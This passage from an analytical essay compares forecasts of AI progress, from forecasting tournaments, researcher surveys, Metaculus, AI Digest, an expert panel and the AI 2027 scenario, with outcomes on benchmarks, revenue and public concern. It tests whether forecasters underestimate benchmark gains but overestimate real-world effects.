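(Both groups gave even less, 2.3% and 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad when it did, in July 2025.)

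These figures are most naturally read as the chances of a score at least as high as the real one. On that reading, the results fell at the 91st, 93rd and 80th percentiles of the superforecasters' forecasts, and at the 79th, 75th and about the 57th percentiles of the experts'. All six are on the side of underprediction, but the experts' QuALITY forecast was close to perfect, and none of the results falls outside a central 90% interval. If the three tests are independent, the superforecasters' average percentile of 88 is a little over two standard errors above 50, and the experts' average of 70 is only about one. The results are probably positively correlated, which would make both differences less significant. The XPT is therefore weak evidence that the experts were biased on benchmarks. The evidence of bias is stronger for the superforecasters, though still weaker than for the Hypermind crowd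 of 2021.

Across all the questions resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. These pooled forecasts may have been slightly better than the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

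The simple rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that move slowly. Their success does not mean that AI forecasters should have assumed no change. On MATH, a forecaster who assumed no change in late 2022 would have predicted about 50% for 2024. The experts' median forecast was 80%, and the true figure was higher still.

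The tournament also asked about climate technology, where superforecasters and experts instead overestimated progress. Green hydrogen, made with renewable electricity, cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been 0.32 million and the experts' 0.60 million.

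The superforecasters expected too little of language models but too much of hydrogen plants, which suggests that they were not simply sceptical about new technology. One possible reason for the difference is that a laboratory can publish a new model as soon as it works, while cheap hydrogen needs factories, cheap electricity and customers. That would resemble the asymmetry, but two climate quantities are weak evidence. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did on both AI and climate, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI benchmarks but less accurate on climate. Some of their advantage on AI may therefore have come from general optimism about technology rather than from knowing more about language models.

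### Why straight lines fit test scores badly

A common explanation for wrong benchmark forecasts is that people extend the recent trend in a straight line, while scores follow an S-curve. A weak model can solve only the few easiest problems, so its score rises slowly. Once it can solve problems of medium difficulty, small improvements raise the score quickly because there are many such problems. Progress slows near the top, where only the hardest problems and any with errors in the answer key remain.

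Log-odds make this pattern easier to work with. If a model answers a share p of the questions correctly, its odds are p divided by (1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A score of 7% has log-odds of ln(0.07/0.93), or −2.59, a score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a score of 93% has log-odds of +2.59. If a model's log-odds rise by the same amount every year, its percentage score follows an S-curve.

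The same rise in log-odds adds a different number of percentage points depending on the starting value, p. For small changes, the gain in p is the rise in log-odds times p(1 − p). A rise of 0.1 adds about 0.65 points at 7%, 2.5 points at 50%, and 0.65 points at 93%.

The next table shows an imaginary benchmark that starts at 7% and gains one unit of log-odds a year. One forecaster sees the score rise by 10 points in the first year and predicts the same rise every year after. Another does the same with the 24-point rise between years 2 and 3.

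| Year | Log-odds | Score | Adding 10 points a year after year 1 | Adding 24 points a year after year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.59 | 7% | | |
| 1 | −1.59 | 17% | | |
| 2 | −0.59 | 36% | 27% | |
| 3 | 0.41 | 60% | 37% | |
| 4 | 1.41 | 80% | 47% | 84% |
| 5 | 2.41 | 92% | 57% | 108% |

The first forecaster's prediction is 33 points too low by year 4. The second forecaster's is a little too high in year 4 and impossible in year 5. The pace of progress did not change, so the same habit makes forecasts too low on a new, hard benchmark and too high on one that models have nearly mastered. Researchers tend to build new benchmarks that current models fail, and forecasting questions tend to be about new benchmarks, which would make underprediction more common in the record.

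The biggest miss was the Hypermind crowd's forecast for MATH, which underestimated the speed of progress. Starting from 6.9%, the crowd forecast scores of 12.7%, 21%, 31% and 52% for the four years. The yearly steps in log-odds are 0.67, 0.60, 0.53 and 0.88, so the crowd was already predicting something like the lower half of an S-curve, and straight-line extrapolation does not explain the miss. By June 2022 the actual score had risen by 2.6 in log-odds, almost four times the step the crowd expected.

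Extending the trend in log-odds would not have improved the next year's forecast either. It gives about 88% for June 2023, which is further from the actual 69.6% than the 85.1% from Steinhardt's straight line, even though that line would have passed 100% before the end of the year. Minerva's jump had combined several improvements, and no equally large set followed within a year. The straight line also did better on MMLU, where GPT-4 scored 86.4%. A straight line through the scores of GPT-3 and Chinchilla points to about 85% in June 2023, and a log-odds line points to 81%.

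Actual progress on MATH was uneven on either scale. Log-odds rose by about 2.0 units a year from March 2021 to June 2022, by 0.8 over the following year, and by about 1.4 a year from then until the end of 2024.

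## AI researchers' dates for dozens of specific tasks

The 2021 and 2022 tournaments covered tests for language models, so they can't show whether the same forecasters would have expected too much of robots. A better source for that question is a series of surveys by AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project, which asked AI researchers when AI would be able to do a long list of tasks, including proving theorems, writing a pop song and folding laundry. Each researcher was assigned tasks at random, so if the dates for essays were too late and the dates for laundry too early, the reason can't be that different kinds of people answered the two questions.

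### Who answered

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the 2016 survey. The team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. Each of the 32 tasks got estimates from a few dozen respondents (30 for laundry folding, for example), so chance alone could move a median by a year or more.

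Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with 738 respondents and a response rate of 17%. For the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues expanded the pool from two publication venues to six and offered $50 for taking part (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%, and about 250 estimates for each task. The 2024 survey had 1,580 respondents (AI Impacts, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*).

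Low response rates bias a survey's results only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. The invitations revealed little about the topic, and 95% of those who began the 2023 survey finished it. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace reports that researchers who took their first degree in Asia were somewhat less likely than average to reply. These researchers also tended to expect human-level AI sooner, so a representative sample would probably have given slightly earlier dates.

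### How three answers become a date

The researchers estimated when a leading lab could do each task if it chose to try, not when a lab would actually do it. Grading the forecasts by what labs have achieved therefore makes them look more optimistic than they were, especially for tasks such as Angry Birds that companies have little reason to attempt.

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half the respondents named years for fixed probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and her colleagues then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This curve climbs from 0% now towards 100% in the distant future, and two numbers set its shape and how far it stretches over time. The fit uses the two numbers that minimise the total squared gap between the curve and the three stated probabilities.

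Lastly, they averaged the probabilities from all the curves at each year. If three respondents' curves stand at 10%, 45% and 95% ten years from now, the average is 50%, so the reported median is ten years, although none of the three respondents gave a 50% chance by then.

A curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three points. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that one respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the curve fitted to their answers gave it 99.98%. Using curves that pass through all three points changed the combined forecasts very little, though. The averages also don't show how much respondents disagreed. When the 2023 survey asked for the chance that AI could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, the middle half of the answers ran from 30% to 90%.

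The form of the question affected the dates more than the curve did. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, people who gave probabilities for fixed periods implied later dates than people who named years. In 2023, the median time until AI can do every human task was 34 years for the first group and 17 for the second. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so both have equal weight in the published figures.

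### Fourteen tasks from the 2016 list

The table gives two medians for each task. The "fitted" median comes from the averaged curves and combines both forms of the question. The paper gives it in years from 2016, rounded here to a date. The other median is the one Scott Alexander used in his Asterisk essay on the survey, and it appears to come only from the people who named years. The two can be far apart, as they are for Go.

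Alexander also graded every task in 2023. The last column uses his grades, except in mathematics, where the dates are based on results that Todd reports. "Not by 2023" means only that Alexander found no system that could do the task then. AI has improved a great deal since, and may now be able to do some of these tasks.

| Group | Task | Fitted median | Alexander's median | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
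| Games | Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2019 | 2019 |
| Games | Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2019 | 2020 | Not by 2023 |
| Games | Beat the best Go players after training on no more games than they have played | 2034 | 2024–25 | Not by 2023 |
| Language and code | Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | 2024 | 2026 | 2021 |
| Language and code | Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a typical person | 2024 | 2026 | 2022 |
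| Language and code | Answer easily searchable factual questions better than an expert | 2023 | 2021 | 2022 |
| Language and code | Give good answers to questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 2026 | 2022 |
| Language and code | Write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade | 2026 | 2023 | 2023 |
| Language and code | Translate as well as a fluent person with no training in translation | 2024 | 2023 | Not by 2023 |
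| Mathematics | Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2050 | 2051 | By 2026 |
| Mathematics | Find and prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2059 | 2066 | 2026, for the proofs |
| Physical work | Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | 2022 | 2021–22 | Not by 2023 |
| Physical work | Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 2024 | 2026 | Not by 2023 |
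| Physical work | Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets with a two-legged robot | 2028 | 2026 | Not by 2023 |

If anything within a year of the fitted median counts as on time, four of the six language and code tasks came early and one came on time. Both mathematics tasks came more than 20 years early. In games, poker was on time and Angry Birds was late. Laundry, the only physical task with a clear result, was late. Translation, Go, LEGO and the race remain open because AI had not done them as of 2023, but their fitted medians were later than that. Using Alexander's medians changes only one of the settled verdicts, moving the history essay from three years early to exactly on time.

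AI can probably translate by now as well as a bilingual person without training, which is all the task requires. But that doesn't tell us whether it reached this level before or after 2024, so we can't count translation as underestimated or overestimated.

The large errors were in mathematics. Todd reports that in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

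These results also imply that AI can do the Putnam task. The Putnam is an undergraduate contest whose problems have known solutions, so a lab whose models can solve open research questions could surely match its best entrants. The theorem task is less clear, because it also requires the AI to come up with the theorems, and people had already posed most of the problems solved in 2026. But even if AI takes another 20 years to learn to come up with theorems, it will complete the task before the median forecast date.

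### Alexander's verdict on the 2016 survey

Alexander graded the researchers "just right" overall. He counted six tasks that came earlier than they predicted and six that came later, and he was impressed that a group surveyed in 2016 had predicted 2023 for the history essay.

His own figures support him on the overall pace. By his medians, the researchers expected AI to do 11 of the 32 tasks by 2023, and by his gradings it had done exactly 11. But only five tasks were in both groups. The six that AI did earlier than expected were transcribing speech, writing simple code, answering two kinds of difficult question, explaining moves in a game, and using a video of a scene to show it from a new angle. The six that it was expected to do but hadn't were three games, laundry, translation and telephone banking.

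Alexander's verdict is therefore an average of errors in opposite directions. The language tasks that came early and the laundry task that came late fit the asymmetry, but the games that came late do not. Telephone banking also fits, because it was one of the few tasks on the list that resembled deployment. The system had to handle all the odd requests that bank customers make without annoying them more than a human operator would.

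Using the fitted medians also changes the conclusion about the overall pace. By those medians, at most eight tasks were expected by 2023, but the same 11 had been done, which suggests that the researchers slightly underestimated progress.

Some of the gradings are open to dispute. Alexander marks the video task as done in 2021 in one table and as not done in another. He dates the history essay to 2023 in a table but to 2022 in his opening paragraph. He also paraphrases the laundry task as folding as well as the best humans, though the survey required only the standard of a typical shop employee. The poker task was unclear too, and commenters on *atari early*, a blog post about the first few tasks to come due, discussed whether a program would have to win only the main event of the World Series or also the events for other styles of poker.

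Fifteen of the 32 tasks could not yet be graded in 2023 because they were neither done nor due. These included all three creative tasks: a song good enough for the US Top 40, a song that listeners can't tell from a new one by Taylor Swift, and a story that makes the bestseller list. The fitted curves put 20 of the 32 tasks within ten years of the survey, so most of the list came due only in 2026.

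### Dates that moved between surveys

The researchers surveyed in 2022 made worse forecasts than those surveyed six years earlier, despite having more evidence. OpenAI released ChatGPT three months after the 2022 survey closed, and a panel of judges ruled that ChatGPT had completed five of the tasks, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

Alexander found that AI had completed nine tasks earlier than the 2022 survey's median forecasts and none later. That count is less damning than it looks, because the earliest median was 2024 and no task could have been late when he graded the forecasts. ChatGPT also completed five of the tasks by itself, so those are closer to one surprise than to five. But respondents had given eight of the nine tasks less than a 10% chance of happening so soon, which is hard to excuse. They also predicted the order poorly. Alexander found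 a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order they expected and the actual order.

AI had already done three of the nine tasks when the survey began. Respondents gave a median date of 2027 for poker, eight years after a program beat elite professionals. They may not have known about that result. Alexander also considers the possibility that people who saw a finished task on a list of future ones assumed they had misunderstood it.

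His broader explanation is that most researchers had never thought about these tasks in detail and chose a delay that sounded reasonable. In both surveys, they gave easy-sounding tasks about three years, middling ones five to ten, and hard ones about fifty. Someone who always answers "seven years" would be right about an event in 2023 if Grace asked in 2016, but six years too late if she asked in 2022.

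The changes in the dates partly support this. If respondents had only been choosing a delay, the dates should have moved six years later, whereas judging the tasks themselves should have kept the dates roughly the same, apart from any new information. The median task moved three years later. The 2025 version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares 18 tasks with the 2016 survey, 15 of which had later dates in 2022 and 2023. The 2016 answers also suggest that respondents had no firm views, since two nearly equivalent descriptions of AI that can do all human work produced medians of 2061 and 2138.

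Some of the 2016 forecasts' success was therefore probably luck. But the respondents did react to evidence on some tasks. Between 2016 and 2022, Alexander's median for the Putnam moved from 2051 to 2027, which was close to correct, and his median for publishable theorems moved from 2066 to 2037. After ChatGPT, the researchers surveyed in 2023 moved 21 of the 32 dates earlier and 11 later, with an average change of only one year.

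### Whether the physical tasks were overpredicted

Folding laundry is the only physical task that researchers clearly expected too early. Its fitted median was 5.6 years, one of the shortest on the list, and Alexander found that it still hadn't been achieved more than a year after that date. Lack of interest is a less convincing explanation for this miss than for Angry Birds, because a machine that folds clothes as fast as a shop employee has obvious commercial value.

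The LEGO task can't support the same verdict. The robot has to build any set, using hardware not designed for the purpose, and no lab would earn much from the ability. If nobody has done it, that may be only weak evidence about whether a well-funded lab could. The fitted curves don't predict the race milestone until 2028, so it can't be late yet.

The 2016 researchers, however, dated physical tasks no later than some written ones. They put LEGO in the same year as simple Python code, and laundry four years before the history essay. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which covers a similar survey from 2019, reports the same ranking. Respondents gave LEGO a median chance of 58% within ten years and laundry 55%, against 50% for Python code and 25% for the essay. Each figure comes from about 20 people, but the gap between laundry and the essay is large.

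This ranking is better evidence for the asymmetry than the single late date, because it does not depend on whether the researchers were optimistic or pessimistic about AI as a whole. They thought folding clothes was easier than writing an essay about the whaling industry, but AI managed the essay first. By 2022 they had reversed the order, with median dates of 2025 for the essay and 2027 for both laundry and LEGO.

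Robotics specialists might have ranked the tasks differently, since researchers who publish at NIPS and ICML mostly work in machine learning. The only available comparison between the two groups is about human-level AI, not specific tasks. Grace and colleagues cite a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, in which roboticists gave a median date of 2065, only a little later than the comparable 2057 for machine-learning researchers.

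Respondents did give a late date to one physical task, installing the electrical wiring in a new home. The 2023 survey added this task, and respondents put it 17 years away, in 2040. Only six of that survey's 39 tasks had medians more than ten years away, and the other five were all in mathematics or research. The researchers may have expected robots to have more trouble with unfamiliar surroundings than with handling cloth, since each house has different cramped spaces to work in, while laundry and LEGO tasks can be done on a laboratory table.

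## Forecast sets that mix benchmarks with real-world outcomes

Almost all the tasks in the AI Impacts surveys were things a laboratory might get a machine to do if it tried. The asymmetry also concerns what happens afterwards, when people buy AI systems, work with them and react to them. In a few sets of forecasts, the same people predicted both test scores and outcomes such as company revenue, the use of AI at work or public opinion.

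Forecast sets that include both benchmarks and real-world outcomes are the best test of whether forecasters err differently on the two. A group's general optimism or pessimism pushes all its answers the same way, so it can't explain a difference between the two kinds of question. The difference may not reflect a mistake about AI either, because forecasters had worse starting data on some real-world questions.

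The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is less useful here because the AI results that the Forecasting Research Institute highlights are about what models can do, while the real-world quantities available for comparison are about climate technology.

### Metaculus questions on scores, chips, papers and share prices

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, commissioned 111 questions about AI progress for a Metaculus tournament with prize money. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers. Prieto sorted these into four groups: benchmark scores, computing power (such as the best performance per dollar of any graphics chip), the number of new papers in particular branches of machine learning, and economic indicators (such as the market value of certain technology companies).

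Taken together, the forecasts did not lean toward underestimating or overestimating. Prieto checked this with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap, at any percentile, between the share of results that fell below it and the share expected from a calibrated forecaster. With 69 results, that gap would have to exceed about 16 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level, and it did not.

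This leaves room for large errors. Prieto also noticed that when a forecast was too optimistic, the result was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts were calibrated, only a fifth of the results below the median would be that low. If roughly half of the 69 results were below the median, at least a quarter of all results fell below the 10th percentile, rather than the expected tenth. That difference of about 15 points is just small enough to pass the test.

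The forecasts were not very accurate either. Metaculus used a log score, which is high when a forecaster puts a lot of probability near the true value and zero when the probability is spread evenly over the permitted range. The average score in this tournament was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. About 30% of the forecasts did no better than an even spread.

Good overall results can hide opposite errors in much larger forecast sets too. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a study of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. Events that forecasters gave a 30% chance happened about 30% of the time, and the same was true at other probabilities. But the researchers also found consistent over- or underestimation in some important subjects.

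In Prieto's analysis, forecasters underpredicted benchmark scores and overpredicted computing power and paper counts. They also overpredicted the economic indicators, but by so little that it could easily have been chance.

To test the differences, Prieto first calculated a 95% confidence interval for each group's average outcome percentile. The interval for benchmarks did not overlap those for computing power and papers, and it overlapped the one for economic indicators by only 2 percentage points. Prieto then used a regression to compare each group's average with the benchmark average. All three were lower, and each difference had a p-value below 0.01, meaning that a gap this large would appear less than 1% of the time if the groups did not really differ. The overlap for economic indicators is consistent with this result, since two averages can differ significantly when their intervals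 overlap slightly.

This is the clearest statistical support for the asymmetry, but it is weaker than the p-values suggest. Both tests treat the questions as independent, but one new model can raise scores on several benchmarks at once. Prieto also doubted that paper counts were a good measure of progress, because over six months they may depend more on conference dates than on how fast a field is growing. Nearly all the questions came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

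Hardly any of the other questions were about practical use, which is a more basic problem. Economic indicators come closest, and forecasts of those showed no significant bias. Prieto's analysis therefore supports the claim that people underestimated benchmark performance relative to other measures of AI progress, but it doesn't show that they overestimated how useful AI would be.

In Dillon's 2021 analysis of Metaculus, forecasters expected about 17.5 of 41 developments and 11 occurred, which seems to point the other way. But all 41 questions covered less than a year, and half covered 77 days or less. Most things stay as they are over such short periods. Some questions also resolved "no" for reasons that had little to do with difficulty. Sometimes nobody seemed to have tried, and in one case a system met the technical standard, but the question also required submitting the result to a journal,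 and nobody had.

Dillon also examined 16 questions with numerical answers. Eight results showed faster progress than forecasters expected and eight showed slower progress. Only two fell in the middle half of the forecast, where about eight would be expected. If the questions were independent, the chance of two or fewer would be about one in 500. The forecasters were far too confident in both directions. Dillon did not compare benchmarks with other subjects, so the analysis is not evidence for or against the asymmetry.

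### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website about developments in AI, collected predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people, most of whom it reached through its newsletter and posts on X. The group was unusual in that half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and about three quarters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less.

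They predicted scores on five benchmarks:

- RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research. A score of 0 means no improvement on the code supplied at the start, and 1 matches a human expert.
- SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems written in the language Python.
- Cybench has tasks from professional hacking competitions, such as breaking into a web application.
- OSWorld has simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document.
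- FrontierMath has several hundred very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. About a quarter are at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level.

The table gives the results Epoch AI reports. Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year if it kept earning at its current rate.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
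|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

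The benchmark forecasts were a little low overall, but not consistently so. Respondents were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. The largest miss was on Cybench, at 1.0 in log-odds. The misses on OSWorld and SWE-bench were 13 and 7 percentage points, but they were almost the same size in log-odds (0.57 and 0.55), which account for points being harder to gain near the top of the scale.

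The FrontierMath forecast was close partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the record score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median after it was about 10% above. Combining the two groups cancelled much of the error.

Many respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts stressed how hard the tasks were but did not extrapolate the trend in scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because such scores would attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents who gave reasons expected companies to train their models specifically for the test and scores to rise quickly to its ceiling. This was reasonable, since the models that Epoch AI has run on the test have together solved 87% of the problems, although no single model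 solved that many in 2025.

Revenue was the biggest surprise, partly because respondents started from an outdated figure. The survey's baseline of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by the end of that year OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct baseline. The outdated figure therefore accounts for about 40% of the gap between forecast and actual revenue. The rest is because respondents underestimated growth. Revenue rose about 4.8-fold in a year, while many of them assumed it would double or triple.

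Another possible explanation is that people thought the question was about total revenue for 2025, which would be lower than annualised revenue. This was probably not the main cause. Of the 33 written explanations Epoch AI checked, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue, two clearly referred to the full year, and 22 were too vague to tell.

Respondents clearly overpredicted only two quantities in the table, SWE-bench Verified and public concern. Those who expected more than 5% of Americans to name technology as the top problem cited job losses and growing worry about AI safety. Most people probably chose a small round number without much thought. The question was about how voters would react to AI, so a low level of concern does not mean that AI was less useful than expected.

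The survey also had questions about whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models could be. Respondents gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance of the same rise for models acting autonomously, and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. All three happened. (OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before the end of the year.)

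The 30% forecast, which mostly concerned biology, was the clearest error. A model could earn a high rating by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by helping someone with basic training create any such threat. Many respondents argued, apparently correctly, that models would not produce new kinds of threats, but they underestimated how much models would help beginners. Three events are too few to show much, since all three would happen about 12% of the time if the forecast probabilities were right and the events were independent. The ratings also describe what a model could help someone do, so they are closer to a benchmark than to a measure of real-world effects.

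Respondents were roughly right about benchmarks, far too low on revenue and too high on public concern, which does not fit the asymmetry. The survey does support the weaker claim that people find real-world effects harder to predict than benchmarks. Some respondents gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. About 80% of these ranges contained the result for benchmarks, compared with 73% for public concern and 58% for revenue. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data on real-world effects to extrapolate from.

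### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began a larger project in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The questions cover broad scenarios as well as AI capabilities, adoption, impact and inputs such as investment. For most quantities, panellists give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles.

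The institute plans to score the forecasts but does not seem to have published a report on the panel's accuracy. The main grading so far comes from Todd, a panel member, who compared his own and others' forecasts with events up to October 2026.

| Outcome | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Median expert: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd, well above the panel's average: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
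| Time horizon at 80% success | Median expert: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI | Most panellists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The panel was much further off on FrontierMath than the AI Digest respondents had been. In August 2025 Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists' forecasts. The AI Digest respondents had correctly forecast 40% for the end of 2025. Who makes a forecast can therefore matter more than whether it is about a benchmark.

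Todd gives two reasons for his error. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also overlooked that a rise from 2% to 4% on a hard test is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts were more accurate after he corrected both mistakes in late 2025.

The panel's experts gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and research that needs new ideas. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution came in September 2026. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict this kind of progress, in a July 2025 forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus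 called "pure fantasy".

LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming competition problems, brought a similar surprise. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* calls the panel's median forecasts low but reports wide disagreement. A quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on the hard problems by 2030.

An AI's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the research organisation METR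 published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. With more than seven months of the year left, models had made most of the progress the panel expected. Todd's forecast of 6 hours still looked about right in October.

The forecast for work is probably not another underprediction, even though 4% was below the later figure of 5.7%. Panellists saw a starting value of 2% for the share of US work hours in which people used generative AI in late 2024, so those who forecast 4% expected use to double. The researchers who produced the 2% figure later revised their method and gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the 5.7% comes from the revised method, use rose by only about 40% from that midpoint. In that case, the forecast was too low as a level and too high as a rate of growth, but the starting range is too wide for either error to mean much.

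That excuse does not apply to the revenue forecasts. By July, revenue had already passed the superforecasters' figure for the end of 2026. Todd's forecast may have been too high. His median for the revenue of the leading AI companies was $225 billion by the end of the year, although he expected the result to fall within his range.

Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd had written that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". This counts against the asymmetry, because people who expected too much of AI in practice should have predicted an economic effect that failed to appear. But the forecast was easy to get right, because large economies seldom change much in 18 months.

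Todd found no clear overpredictions, partly because of when he graded the forecasts. Progress can exceed a forecast for 2030 years early, but the forecast can't be shown to be too high until 2030. In October 2026, the panel's FrontierMath forecast had already proved too low, while any forecasts that were too high by as much were still unresolved.

In one question, panellists predicted what share of US ride-hailing trips in 2027 and 2030 would use driverless vehicles, defined as those that need no human intervention, at least in certain places or conditions. For 2030, the median expert expected 20% and the median member of the public 12%. The share was about 0.27% in late 2024, so it would have to roughly double every year for six years to reach the experts' figure. The 2027 share will not be known until that year is over.

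Some members of the public had accuracy scores from earlier studies, and those with worse scores tended to predict more driverless trips. This is at most weak evidence that the higher forecasts are too optimistic, because the correlation was weak and people with worse scores were also more optimistic about the Millennium Prize Problems, where optimism turned out to be right.

### AI 2027 and predictions about politics

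The AI 2027 scenario also covers both kinds of outcome, but its errors nearly reverse the asymmetry. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that coding scores rose more slowly than in the scenario and revenue rose slightly faster. In the scenario, the top SWE-bench Verified score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score by then was 74.5%. The scenario put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $18 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. By September 2026 the revenue gap had widened. The scenario's largest AI company was earning $38 billion, while Todd reports that Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

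Unlike revenue, company valuation rose more slowly than in the scenario. The scenario had a leading AI company worth $500 billion by June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, about six months after publication.

The estimate of the overall pace, about 65% and later revised to about 75%, depends on how such different measures are combined. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped similar predictions before averaging, so that subjects with many predictions would not dominate, and got between 58% and 66%. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Todd puts the overall pace at 70% to 90%.

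Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the authors' forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained a mistake. The extra speed that AI gives to AI research is partly a matter of judgment, and it fell behind the scenario mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of its starting value.

The scenario expected very rapid progress, but it was also right about some practical weaknesses. It predicted that AI agents in 2025 would be impressive in selected examples but unreliable in practice, and slow to be widely adopted as personal assistants, while more specialised coding agents would begin to change programmers' work. Lifland and Kokotajlo judge this mostly correct.

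Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that technical forecasts held up well and that political and cultural ones mostly did not. The main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. It correctly predicted chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering, followed by agents that work in groups, and it was about right on the size of the largest training run in 2024. But it also predicted a flood of AI propaganda, AI systems that would shift people's political views, and an internet split into separate ideological worlds. Kokotajlo has since said that there was less propaganda than he feared and that he was probably wrong about persuasion. AI 2027 likewise predicted that China would merge its AI laboratories' work by mid-2026, but China's leading companies still compete.

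All of these failed predictions overestimated how much AI would change politics or culture, just as the AI Digest respondents overestimated public concern. But scenario writers describe changes that might happen and rarely list what will stay the same, so most of the errors a reader can find are predicted changes that did not happen. Specific political predictions can also fail in many ways. For example, the internet could have divided along many different lines, or not at all. Some of the predicted changes may just be late, since Nardo thinks AI had little effect on politics until the middle of 2026.

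Nardo's list of successful technical forecasts includes a financial one. In 2021 Kokotajlo correctly expected that by 2023 AI companies would earn enough to recover the cost of training runs worth more than $100 million. Across these sets, forecasters predicted revenue either about right or too low, so their record on revenue was closer to their record on benchmarks than on public opinion. The sets therefore best fit a narrow version of the asymmetry, in which forecasters overestimated how soon society would react to AI but not how much customers would pay for it.

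## Forecasts of driverless cars, automated radiology, robots and AI workers

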